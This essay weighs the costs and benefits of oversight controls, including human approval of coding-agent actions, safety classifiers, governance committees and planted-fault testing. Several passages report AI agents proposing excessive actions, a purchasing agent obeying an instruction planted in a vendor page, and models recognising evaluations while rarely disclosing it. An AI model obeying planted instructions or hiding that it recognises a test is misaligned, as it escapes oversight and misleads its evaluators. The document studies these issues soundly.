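The evidence is better for asking users about limits in advance. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, then resubmitted the same recorded actions to the checkers. The checkers wrongly approved 8% to 26% of the excessive actions, compared with 67% to 92% when the researchers repeated the original requests. False stops also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. When the agents redid 384 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions. The researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, so a real user who forgets to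 mention a limit would get less protection.

A question asked in advance also has to settle whether the agent may act. Yan had a third group write standing rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information, with each rule set to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the suspect actions when prompted. This group blocked about 40% of the suspect actions, fewer than the people who had no rules.

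The opposite mistake is to infer too much from an approval given out of fatigue. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach instead of only the current step. Otherwise, an engineer may have to refuse several versions of the same bad idea.

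### When the law requires a person

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight required. The requirement then becomes symbolic, and the false sense of security it creates helps agencies justify using flawed algorithms. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

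Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must have the right information, notice what is relevant and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention they can carry out in the time available. The coding firm's engineer can easily intervene, because she only has to click "no". She is much more likely to miss or misinterpret the danger, so giving her more authority would change very little.

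Article 14 probably doesn't apply to the firm's agent, and for most high-risk systems it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could let a classifier check individual commands while people set the limits, watch for patterns across many sessions and keep the power to stop the system. This arrangement would still need to be tested for effective oversight, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* acknowledges that the legal criteria are hard to turn into tests. Planting dangerous commands would at least let an inspector measure how many the overseers catch.

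When a classifier handles routine approvals, people who rarely check an agent's work may lose the skill to do so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* calls this a central dilemma of relying on AI. Auto mode returns decisions to the user after repeated blocks, when something may be wrong and the user may not have judged a command for weeks.

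## How excess assurance defeats a mission

Reviewing requests carefully can do more damage to the work than approving them unread, because projects have to wait for the review. If the wait is long enough, staff may bypass the review, sponsors may abandon their projects, and politicians may postpone or withdraw a safeguard they once supported.

### Waiting for committees

In its critique of stacked AI committees, Stanford Law School calls each committee a "synchronization point", where a project stops until the members next meet. The critique's example has four committees, for governance, ethics, technology assessment and post-implementation review, so a project could have to wait for four separate meetings. The critique includes no estimate of the total delay.

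Suppose a project must pass four committees one after another, and each committee meets once a month, on unrelated dates. On average, the project waits half a month for a committee's next meeting. If each committee approves projects 80% of the time and otherwise defers them to its next meeting, a project needs an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 meetings with each committee, so repeat visits add a quarter of a month. Each committee therefore takes 0.75 months on average, and all four take three months. If the committees discuss the project for an hour at each meeting, they discuss it for an average of five hours in those three months.

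| Arrangement | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| One committee, monthly | 0.75 months |
| Four at the same time, monthly | 1.4 months |
| Four in sequence, monthly, on unrelated dates | 3 months |
| Four in sequence, all meeting on the same day each month | 4.5 months |
| Four in sequence, quarterly, on unrelated dates | 9 months |

Most of the delay comes from the committees' meeting schedules. Even if every committee approved it at the first meeting, the project would still wait two months. Submitting it to all four at once would greatly shorten the delay, unless one committee demanded changes that the others then had to review.

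The Stanford critique also warns of a "veto chain", in which any one objection stops a project. If each committee independently rejects 5% of projects outright, four committees together reject about 19% and seven reject about 30%. Whether that is bad depends on which projects they reject.

The critique is based on the structure of the committees and includes no measurements of actual delays. Real committees may settle easy cases by e-mail, and a post-implementation review would normally take place after launch, so it shouldn't delay it. Without that review, the expected wait falls to two and a quarter months. Even according to the critique, organisations in health care and finance might benefit from slowing decisions down, provided they do so deliberately. Delay can be the purpose of a control, as when an AI developer holds back a model until it passes a safety test.

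### Waiting for a busy reviewer

A single reviewer who works every day can cause long delays too. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and one person handles cases in order of arrival. If the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, the average wait before a review starts is u/(1 − u) times the average review length. That is 4 times the average review length when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times at 95%.

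Suppose an engineer at the coding firm works 40 hours a week reviewing software releases, and each review takes her two hours. With 16 releases a week, she is busy 80% of the time, and a release waits eight working hours, or one day. With 19 releases a week, she is busy 95% of the time, and a release waits 38 hours, or nearly a working week. The three extra releases add six hours of work but make every release wait almost five times as long. With 20 a week, the queue would keep growing.

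As a reviewer's schedule fills, the wait for her review grows quickly because she cannot save an idle hour on a quiet Tuesday for a busy Thursday. The less slack she has, the longer each burst of work takes to clear. A manager who keeps reviewers fully occupied will therefore create long queues, although the payroll will look efficient.

The model probably overstates the delay in many offices. If every review took exactly two hours, the average wait would be half as long, and if releases also arrived on a schedule, it would be shorter still. Reviewers can also hurry when the queue is long. If the engineer cut her reviews to 90 minutes, the average wait at 19 releases a week would fall from 38 hours to less than four, but that helps only if the shorter reviews catch about as many faults.

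Surveys suggest that governance slows AI projects, but they don't show by how much. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* reports that OneTrust, which sells governance software, surveyed 1,200 business decision-makers in mid-2026. 96% said that governance requirements had "slowed or complicated" at least one AI initiative in the past year. Respondents could agree because of a single extra form, so the figure is weak evidence that the delays were excessive.

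### Going around the process

In the OneTrust survey, 33% of respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. Users of coding agents do something similar when they switch off approval prompts.

Whole organisations also bypass their own rules. In a survey published by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) in September 2026, 47% of senior AI executives knew of their organisation bypassing its governance process to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). The survey covered 202 decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). Press accounts word the finding slightly differently, with EconoTimes referring to "an urgent deployment" and Neely to meeting a deadline at some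 point. All of these wordings count a company that bypassed its process for one launch the same as one that does so every week.

Bypassing review can leave the riskiest work with the least supervision. Skipping a review can get a manager into trouble, so it is worth doing only when a delay would seriously harm the project. Managers have no reason to skip review for routine projects, which pass quickly. An ambitious project with a fixed launch date raises more questions, waits longer and has more powerful sponsors, who can demand an exception.

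Suppose a company launches 80 routine AI projects a year, each with a 1% chance of serious failure, and 20 ambitious ones, each with a 10% chance. Suppose also that a review prevents half of all failures.

| Projects reviewed | Reviews a year | Expected serious failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 |
| All | 100 | 1.4 |
| Only the routine ones | 80 | 2.4 |
| Only the ambitious ones | 20 | 1.8 |

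If all 20 ambitious projects bypass review, the company can still report 80% compliance. But its 80 reviews prevent only 0.4 failures a year, while reviewing just those 20 projects would prevent 1.0.

The EY survey doesn't show whether this happens, since urgent projects are not always dangerous and managers might mostly skip reviews for tools they consider harmless. It also doesn't show that heavy governance caused the bypassing. In Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026), a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton blamed competition, saying that "competitive FOMO", or fear of missing out, "is real". In Grant Thornton's survey of 950 business leaders, 48% said their boards had not set any expectations for AI governance, so excessive board demands are unlikely to be the problem at those companies.

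Complaints about governance barriers can be hard to interpret. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) reports that 48% of technology firms said governance or compliance barriers contributed to disappointing results from AI, but it also concludes that many such firms are limited by a lack of internal governance. A missing policy can hold up a project as much as an excessive one, because nobody knows who may approve the project.

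The EY survey also suggests that the skipped reviews may have been useful. Among organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely writes that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY sells assurance, and the figure does not show how serious the problems were. Still, if people avoid a useful review because it is slow, speeding it up would help and abolishing it would be a mistake.

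### The Michigan intensive-care checklist

A well-known case from American medicine shows how assurance can interrupt a project meant to improve safety. In 2004 and 2005, more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had designed a safety programme with a five-step checklist. According to The Hospitalist, the steps included washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, and federal health officials had already identified all five as effective. The researchers suspected that busy staff often skipped some of them.

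In 2006, researchers led by Peter Pronovost reported that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months. The study had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to this large fall.

Federal rules require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to approve most federally funded research on people. Participants must also give informed consent unless the board waives the requirement. The Johns Hopkins board had classified the programme as exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the rules, investigated after receiving a written complaint. In July it ruled that the programme was not exempt and that the university had failed to ensure that the consent requirements were met for both patients and staff (OHRP, 2007).

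OHRP had a strong case under the rules. The exemption the board had used covers only studies of existing records, but this programme changed patients' care and collected new data. The researchers had also listed hypotheses in their application and called the programme a "study intervention" in their article. Johns Hopkins argued that the hospitals were improving quality, not doing research, and OHRP answered that an activity can be both.

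By 6 November, the Michigan hospital association had advised hospitals to suspend everything related to the programme until a board approved it, according to OHRP's letter to the association. Johns Hopkins had told its lead researcher to do the same, and he had confirmed that data collection for the programme had stopped, according to OHRP's letter to the university that day. The association and the university suspended the programme after OHRP found them in breach, although Relias Media's *Consider informed consent issues with QI initiatives* says that regulators "shut the program down". The letters don't show whether doctors ever stopped using the checklist at the bedside.

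The Johns Hopkins board approved the project on 4 January 2008. Six weeks later, OHRP (2008) closed the case and said the approval had been unnecessary. By then, hospitals were using the checklist only to care for patients and were sending the university only data without patients' identities, so the university was no longer doing research on people. OHRP added that the original study would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent.

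The dispute was therefore over a small amount of additional protection, but it stopped the programme's data collection for at least two months. It also led Johns Hopkins to begin checking its other proposals for federally funded quality improvement. Pronovost told Foubister that "an awful lot of quality improvement" had stalled elsewhere, though he had an obvious interest in the dispute and did not say how many projects had stalled. He also told Relias Media, in *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs*, that requiring approval at every site would be a problem for rural hospitals, which make up 40% of hospitals in Michigan.

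Ethicists disagreed about the case. Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* summarises two editorials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published that February. The first argued that researchers can justifiably go without consent in low-risk studies where asking for it is impractical. The second argued that more bureaucracy around quality improvement would do patients more harm than good.

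The rules also gave hospitals a perverse incentive to change patients' care without studying whether the change helped. A hospital could introduce the checklist without asking an ethics board, but needed the board's approval to take part in research on whether the checklist worked.

The Michigan case is good evidence that a review can interrupt valuable work while adding little protection, although the work survived. The interruption was also partly due to too little care at the start. If the Johns Hopkins board had put the study through the faster review in 2003, the complaint would probably have had no consequences.

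### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

A safeguard can also lose political support before it takes effect. The EU's AI Act was due to impose its main requirements on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

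The official explanation is that technical standards were late. These standards turn the law's general demands, such as managing risk, into specific procedures, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. On 10 July 2026, three weeks before the deadline, none was finished, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The standard for quality management had passed its final vote but had not been published. Those for risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still open for public comment, and those for bias and data quality would not reach that stage until September.

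A second explanation is that the rules were too burdensome. The European Commission said it wanted to lighten regulatory burdens when it proposed the change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and it estimated possible savings of hundreds of millions of euros. But it wrote that the proposal would not alter the substantive requirements for high-risk systems. If legislators had thought those requirements excessive, they would probably have cut more of them. They did move machinery to separate rules, but they rejected the Commission's plan to stop registering systems that providers judge exempt from the high-risk category, according to the law firm Cooley. The Commission had also wanted to drop companies' duty to teach their staff about AI, but legislators kept a softer version of it.

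Industry pressure is a third explanation. Cooley writes that companies and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace. The Commission held many private meetings with interested parties in 2025, relied mainly on its own analysis and did not prepare a full impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical. Companies therefore had the chance to influence the proposal, but this does not show that they changed the outcome. The missing standards were also a good argument for delay, so it is hard to separate the effect of industry pressure from the effect of the missing standards.

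The Commission had proposed applying the rules only after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with final deadlines in case they weren't. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). This preference might suggest standards were not their only concern, but fixed dates also make planning easier and prevent slow standards work from delaying the law again.

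The missing standards are the best-supported reason for the delay. Company pressure and worries about burden better explain parts of the law that had little to do with standards, such as the lighter paperwork for mid-sized firms. Legislators were still willing to regulate AI. The same law banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot began on schedule in August 2026. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that the high-risk rules demand too much, and much better evidence that the EU set a deadline before anyone had worked out how companies should show that they comply.

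Some of the protection lost through the delay may never come back. Cuatrecasas explains that a company that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

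## Setting recurring cost against the losses avoided

A long wait for a review may be worthwhile if the review prevents a large enough loss. To find out, an organisation can draw up a yearly account for each control:

net value = N·p·d·L − N·r − N·(1 − p)·f·s − F

The control handles N cases a year. A share p of them are dangerous, and it catches a share d of those. Each one it catches would have cost L, so the control avoids a loss of N·p·d·L a year. Reviewing every case at r each costs N·r. The control also wrongly stops a share f of the harmless cases, at a cost of s each. F is the cost that doesn't depend on the number of cases, including upkeep and delay.

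L should include all the damage a failure does before anyone notices it. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine an AI purchasing agent that obeys an instruction planted in a vendor's catalogue page. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

The cost of a delay should include only what the organisation permanently loses. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), does not count oil left in a field while engineers work on the platform as lost production, because the company can sell it later. The company may count little more than interest on the postponed income. Similarly, a software release that goes out a week late loses a week's benefit, not its whole value.

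### Two ways to check a coding agent

Suppose two of the coding firm's 100,000 yearly actions are dangerous, and each dangerous action would cost the firm €20,000. This is fewer dangerous actions than in the earlier examples. The firm can have an engineer or a classifier check every action. The detection rates come from Anthropic's experiment with seeded commands, and the other values are assumptions.

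| | Engineer | Classifier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, actions a year | 100,000 | 100,000 | Assumed |
| p, share that are dangerous | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Assumed |
| d, detection rate | 13.6% | 89% | Measured |
| L, loss per failure | €20,000 | €20,000 | Assumed |
| r, review cost per action | €0.50 | €0.01 | Assumed |
| f, false-stop rate | 0 | 1% | Assumed |
| s, cost of a false stop | – | €2 | Assumed |
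| F, fixed and delay costs | 0 | 0 | Assumed |

The engineer's reviews cost €50,000 a year and avoid losses of 2 × 0.136 × €20,000 = €5,440, so the firm loses about €44,600 on them. Even if she caught every dangerous action, the reviews would avoid only €40,000. Each review costs €0.50, for 30 seconds of her time at €60 an hour. If she spent only five seconds on each action, the reviews would cost about €8,300, still more than they save.

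The classifier costs €1,000 to run and €2,000 in false stops, and it avoids €35,600 in losses. The firm gains about €32,600, so the classifier would pay for itself if its fixed costs were no higher than that. Each false stop is counted as €2, for two minutes of an engineer's time. The real cost may be lower, because Anthropic measured a false-stop rate of 0.4% and most false stops only make the agent retry once.

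Both results hold even if the assumed number of dangerous actions is far off. With the other values unchanged, the engineer's reviews would save more than they cost only if there were more than 18 dangerous actions a year, while the classifier would do so with just one every six years.

The same account can help a firm decide how strict a control should be. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier's quick first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false stops to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. For the coding firm, the second stage would save €16,200 a year in false stops and add €4,160 in losses, so it is worth having. If each failure cost €1 million, the extra losses would be €208,000, and the firm should use the first stage alone. The two options break even when a failure costs about €78,000.

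That comparison is rough, because Anthropic's test included only 52 dangerous actions. The stricter setting would also interrupt the firm's staff up to 34 times a day, and they might start overriding it without checking.

### Average and marginal value

Now suppose each failure costs €1 million, perhaps because the database holds the firm's customer records. The engineer's reviews would be a bargain only if the firm has no classifier, in which case they would avoid €272,000 in losses a year for €50,000.

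In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only six of those 116. Adding the engineer to the classifier would therefore avoid another 2 × 6/1,053 × €1 million, or about €11,400 a year, in losses. The firm would be about €38,600 a year worse off.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of checking | Total with losses of €20,000 each | Total with losses of €1 million each |
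|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | €40,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Engineer alone | €50,000 | €84,600 | €1,778,000 |
| Classifier alone | €3,000 | €7,400 | €223,000 |
| Both | €53,000 | €57,200 | €261,600 |

The totals include the cost of checking and the remaining expected losses. The classifier alone is the cheapest arrangement for either size of loss.

The engineer's reviews prevent an average of €5.44 in losses per euro spent when she works alone, but only about an additional 23 cents per euro when the classifier is already in place. A firm that judged each control by what it achieves alone would keep both and count some of the same protection twice. The separate figures, €272,000 for the engineer and €1.78 million for the classifier, add up to more than the €2 million the firm could lose.

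At her present detection rate, the engineer's reviews would pay for themselves if a failure cost more than about €4.4 million. If a failure cost €1 million, she would have to catch about 23% of what the classifier missed, whereas the testers caught 5%. A developer checking her own project might reach that rate, so the firm should measure how much its own staff catch before it drops the reviews.

### Rare disasters

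For some disasters, nobody has a reliable value for the probability p. Break-even analysis avoids the need for one by calculating how much a programme would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Suppose a programme costs €5 million a year and guards against a disaster that would cost €10 billion. The programme is worth its cost if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by more than €5 million ÷ €10 billion, or 1 in 2,000.

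How demanding that is depends on how likely the disaster is without the programme. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the programme needs to remove only a twentieth of the risk. At 1 in 1,000, it must remove half. At 1 in 10,000, even a perfect programme would be worth only €1 million a year. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on which of these cases is closest.

Break-even analysis is also easy to abuse. A 1 in 2,000 reduction in yearly risk sounds so small that supporters of almost any programme can say it surely achieves that much. If supporters of ten programmes each say so, the claimed reductions add up to 1 in 200, which is impossible if the total risk was only 1 in 1,000. An organisation should therefore add up the claims for all its programmes and check the sum against the total risk.

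### Quality-cost accounting

Manufacturers have kept similar accounts for decades. In the 1950s, the American engineer Armand Feigenbaum divided the cost of quality into the costs of preventing defects, looking for them (appraisal), and dealing with the damage they cause (failure). A factory should aim for the lowest total, and more inspection lowers the total only while each extra inspection costs less than the failures it avoids would have.

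The coding firm's totals include appraisal and failure costs but no prevention costs. Suppose limiting the agent's permissions halves the number of dangerous actions. With the classifier in place and losses of €1 million each, this would avoid another €110,000 a year, almost ten times as much as adding the engineer. Separating prevention from appraisal helps managers remember to consider such changes before adding another check.

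Quality-cost accounting suits factories because defects turn up every week and somebody records what they cost. At the coding firm, the classifier would let through a dangerous action about once every four and a half years. In roughly four years out of five, the accounts would show the cost of the classifier and no failures, so the classifier would look like a waste of money. For rare failures, the firm has to enter the expected loss every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

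### The Gordon-Loeb limit

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should spend on protecting a set of data. Suppose v is the probability of a breach with existing security, L is the loss from a breach, and S is the probability of a breach after the firm spends another z on security. The net benefit is (v − S)·L − z. The firm should keep spending until the last euro reduces the expected loss by one euro.

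In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe a hypothetical manufacturer that would lose $100 million if one of its databases were breached. The chance of a breach is 20%, so the expected loss is $20 million. Under the assumptions in the example, spending $1 million on security cuts the expected loss to $10 million. A second million cuts it to $6.7 million, a third to $5 million and a fourth to $4 million. The fourth million reduces the expected loss by only $1 million, so the company should stop there.

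Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that ideal spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the simplest case, each extra euro removes the same small share a of the remaining risk, so spending z reduces the probability of a loss from v to S = v·e^(−az). If the loss would be L and x = a·v·L, ideal spending is ln(x)/a for x above 1, which is a share ln(x)/x of the expected loss. That share peaks at 1/e when x = e. Gordon and Loeb proved the same limit for two other families of curves.

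Darapaneni and colleagues apply this limit to AI agents. They advise spending no more than a third of the expected harm on controls and say a programme that spends more is "over-insuring". The advice is too strict, because the limit depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but where the ideal spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, it approached 100%.

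Later mathematicians showed that the 37% limit holds if S is "log-convex", according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). This means that each extra euro removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the euro before it. A control that works only once it is complete breaks this condition. For example, if the coding firm could eliminate an expected loss of €40,000 by rebuilding its system for €30,000 a year, it should do so, even though that is 75% of the expected loss.

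A control can cost less than 37% of the expected loss and still not be worthwhile. If each loss is €1 million, the classifier leaves an expected loss of €220,000, so the limit for further spending is about €81,000. The engineer costs €50,000, well below that limit, but she avoids only €11,400 in losses. Gordon and Loeb's starting question, whether the next euro spent saves at least a euro, is a better guide than the percentage.

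The original model also sets one fixed amount, but attacks tend to come in bursts. In simulations from *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025), a firm that raised its spending after each attack did better than one with a fixed budget. The coding firm might similarly tighten its checks for a few weeks after finding a malicious package, then relax them.

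### Gross disproportion

British safety law deliberately favours protection over cost. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the leading case on that phrase is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). As quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner can refuse a safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. According to HSE, the court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

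HSE has no formula for deciding when a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, so an employer should pay for a measure even if it costs up to three times the value of its benefit. For risks to the public, they used a factor of 2 when the risk was low and 10 when it was high.

The checklist applies the idea to a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including £1,336,800 for each death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. If that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. The result depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, eliminating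 the risk would be worth about £930,000 before applying any factor.

The rule covers risks to people's health and safety, so it wouldn't apply to a lost database, but it would apply if the coding firm's €1 million losses were injuries. Adding the engineer to the classifier costs about 4.4 times what it saves, so the firm could do without her if the limit were a factor of 3, but not if it were 10. HSE also warns that inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the limit by less than this is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. Since 4.4 is only about 1.5 times the limit of 3, the firm would need better evidence before refusing.

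A company can't use a comparison of costs and avoided losses to justify departing from established good practice unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. This rule stops companies from dropping useful safeguards on the basis of optimistic estimates, but it can also preserve a common practice that nobody has tested.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that the nuclear industry's reading of the rules on risk has drifted towards excessive caution. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation exposure from nuclear sites, less than 1% of the 2.6 that an average person in the UK receives from all sources. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. The government also wants more reactors quickly, so it has its own reason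 to find the existing standard excessive.

*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of 47 recommendations by late September. Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The law firm Burges Salmon, which made a submission to the review behind these reforms, would go further by asking only what is proportionate, not what is grossly disproportionate, which would remove the deliberate tilt towards safety. That tilt is easiest to defend when companies are likely to underestimate the harm they cause, and hardest when they have already made cautious assumptions throughout the calculation.

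### Losses that are hard to count

Many people object to putting a price on a death or a loss of privacy. HSE's figure for a death is the value of small reductions in risk spread over many people, not the amount anyone would accept for their own life. An organisation that refuses to name a price still implies one when it chooses its controls. If the coding firm keeps both the engineer and the classifier, its spending makes sense only if a failure costs at least €4.4 million, and people can argue about whether that is plausible.

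Legal rights and duties need different treatment. HSE doesn't let companies use cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty or to justify an intolerable risk. Darapaneni and colleagues similarly treat a legal requirement for human review as fixed, and the firm looks for the cheapest arrangement that meets it. This approach also shows how much the requirement adds to the firm's costs, which lawmakers may want to know even if they decide to keep it.

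A second objection is that the organisation doing the calculation may not bear the full loss. Suppose a deleted database costs the coding firm €20,000 and its customers €980,000. Without a classifier, the engineer's reviews would save the firm and its customers a combined €222,000 a year after costs, but the firm would refuse them because it counts only its own €20,000 loss. A later version of the Gordon-Loeb model adds outsiders' losses to L, but the firm will use the larger figure only if it has a reason to, such as liability to its customers or a regulation.

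A total that includes everyone can still hide who suffers. Itkin (2026), in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, simulated a network of 240 users whose posts a regulator polices with an unreliable classifier. When the classifier made more false accusations, the total value of what users produced hardly changed. But a measure that scored misses, false stops and enforcement separately, and gave extra weight to the few users who connect different communities, more than doubled. The weighting itself made errors affecting those users count for more, and in one test their dangerous posts spread no further than anyone else's. The simulation is still a good reason to calculate costs and avoided losses separately for each group a control affects.

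The third objection is that a yearly average doesn't show whether a loss can be undone. A 1 in 2,000 chance of losing €10 billion has the same average as a certain loss of €5 million, but a company that goes bankrupt can't make up the loss in later years. An organisation can therefore reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they buy insurance. It can also reasonably keep a doubtful control for longer when the possible harm is permanent, since it can still abolish the control next year.

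But irreversibility raises L without making a weak control more effective. Suppose a single €1 million loss would close the coding firm. With the classifier alone, the firm could expect such a loss about every 4.5 years, and adding the engineer would extend that to about 4.8 years. A firm that might not survive losing its database would do far better to spend the €50,000 on backups that the agent can't delete.

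## Estimating how many failures a control prevents

The accuracy of the coding firm's accounts depends on its estimate of how many failures each control prevents, but the firm can count only the failures that get through. If it loses one database in a year, the engineer may have missed the year's only dangerous action, caught one of two, or caught nine of ten, so her approvals may have prevented no losses, one loss or nine.

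A year without losses is also hard to interpret. The firm has about a four in five chance of such a year with the classifier in place, and would be certain of one if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. The firm can therefore learn little from one such year about whether the classifier is preventing losses or there were none to prevent.

### Planting known faults

A firm can measure a control's detection rate by planting harmless faults and counting how many the control catches, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands. At two dangerous actions a year, the coding firm would wait 50 years to see 100 real ones, but it could plant 100 in a few weeks. If the control caught 89 of those, its true detection rate for such commands would probably be between 81% and 94%.

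Many airports test their X-ray screeners this way. Software adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the object. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million inserted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, so the inserted images help to tell strong screeners from weak ones.

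Results from inserted images are a less reliable guide to the detection rate itself. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, lower than their rate for inserted images. Judging individual screeners also takes a lot of data. About 100 images per screener were enough for an initial rough comparison, but a score reliable enough to justify sending someone for retraining took roughly 160 to 320.

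Even a perfectly measured detection rate doesn't show how often real dangers occur. A classifier that catches 89% of planted commands prevents no failures if the agent never attempts a dangerous one.

### When people or models recognise the test

Some screeners say they spot inserted images because they look artificial. For example, a bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners a sample of 600 such images, with and without the inserted objects. About one image in six had a visible flaw, but the researchers estimated that removing the flaws would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

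Easy hiding places distorted the results much more. The detection rate was about ten points lower when the researchers excluded images inserted into uncluttered bags, and a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered one. The coding firm would make the same mistake if it planted only commands that obviously delete the database. Catching those would not show that the control can catch a malicious package with a respectable name.

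Planting faults also changes the behaviour it measures. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, such as when they appear in 2% of images instead of 50%. Airports insert threat images partly to keep screeners alert. But if the coding firm plants commands for only a month, its engineer will probably catch a smaller share of dangerous commands during the rest of the year than she did in the test.

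AI models can recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

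The study did not examine whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the test is real, so testers can't just adjust the result in one direction. They also can't rely on models to disclose that they have recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Planting faults among real tasks, as airports do among real bags, probably makes them harder to recognise than faults in a purpose-built test.

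### Assigning a control at random

A high detection rate doesn't prove that a control reduces harm. The most direct test is to introduce the control in randomly chosen workplaces and count the failures both there and in the workplaces without it.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator in effect ran an experiment by picking some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The plausible ranges are wide, from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs.

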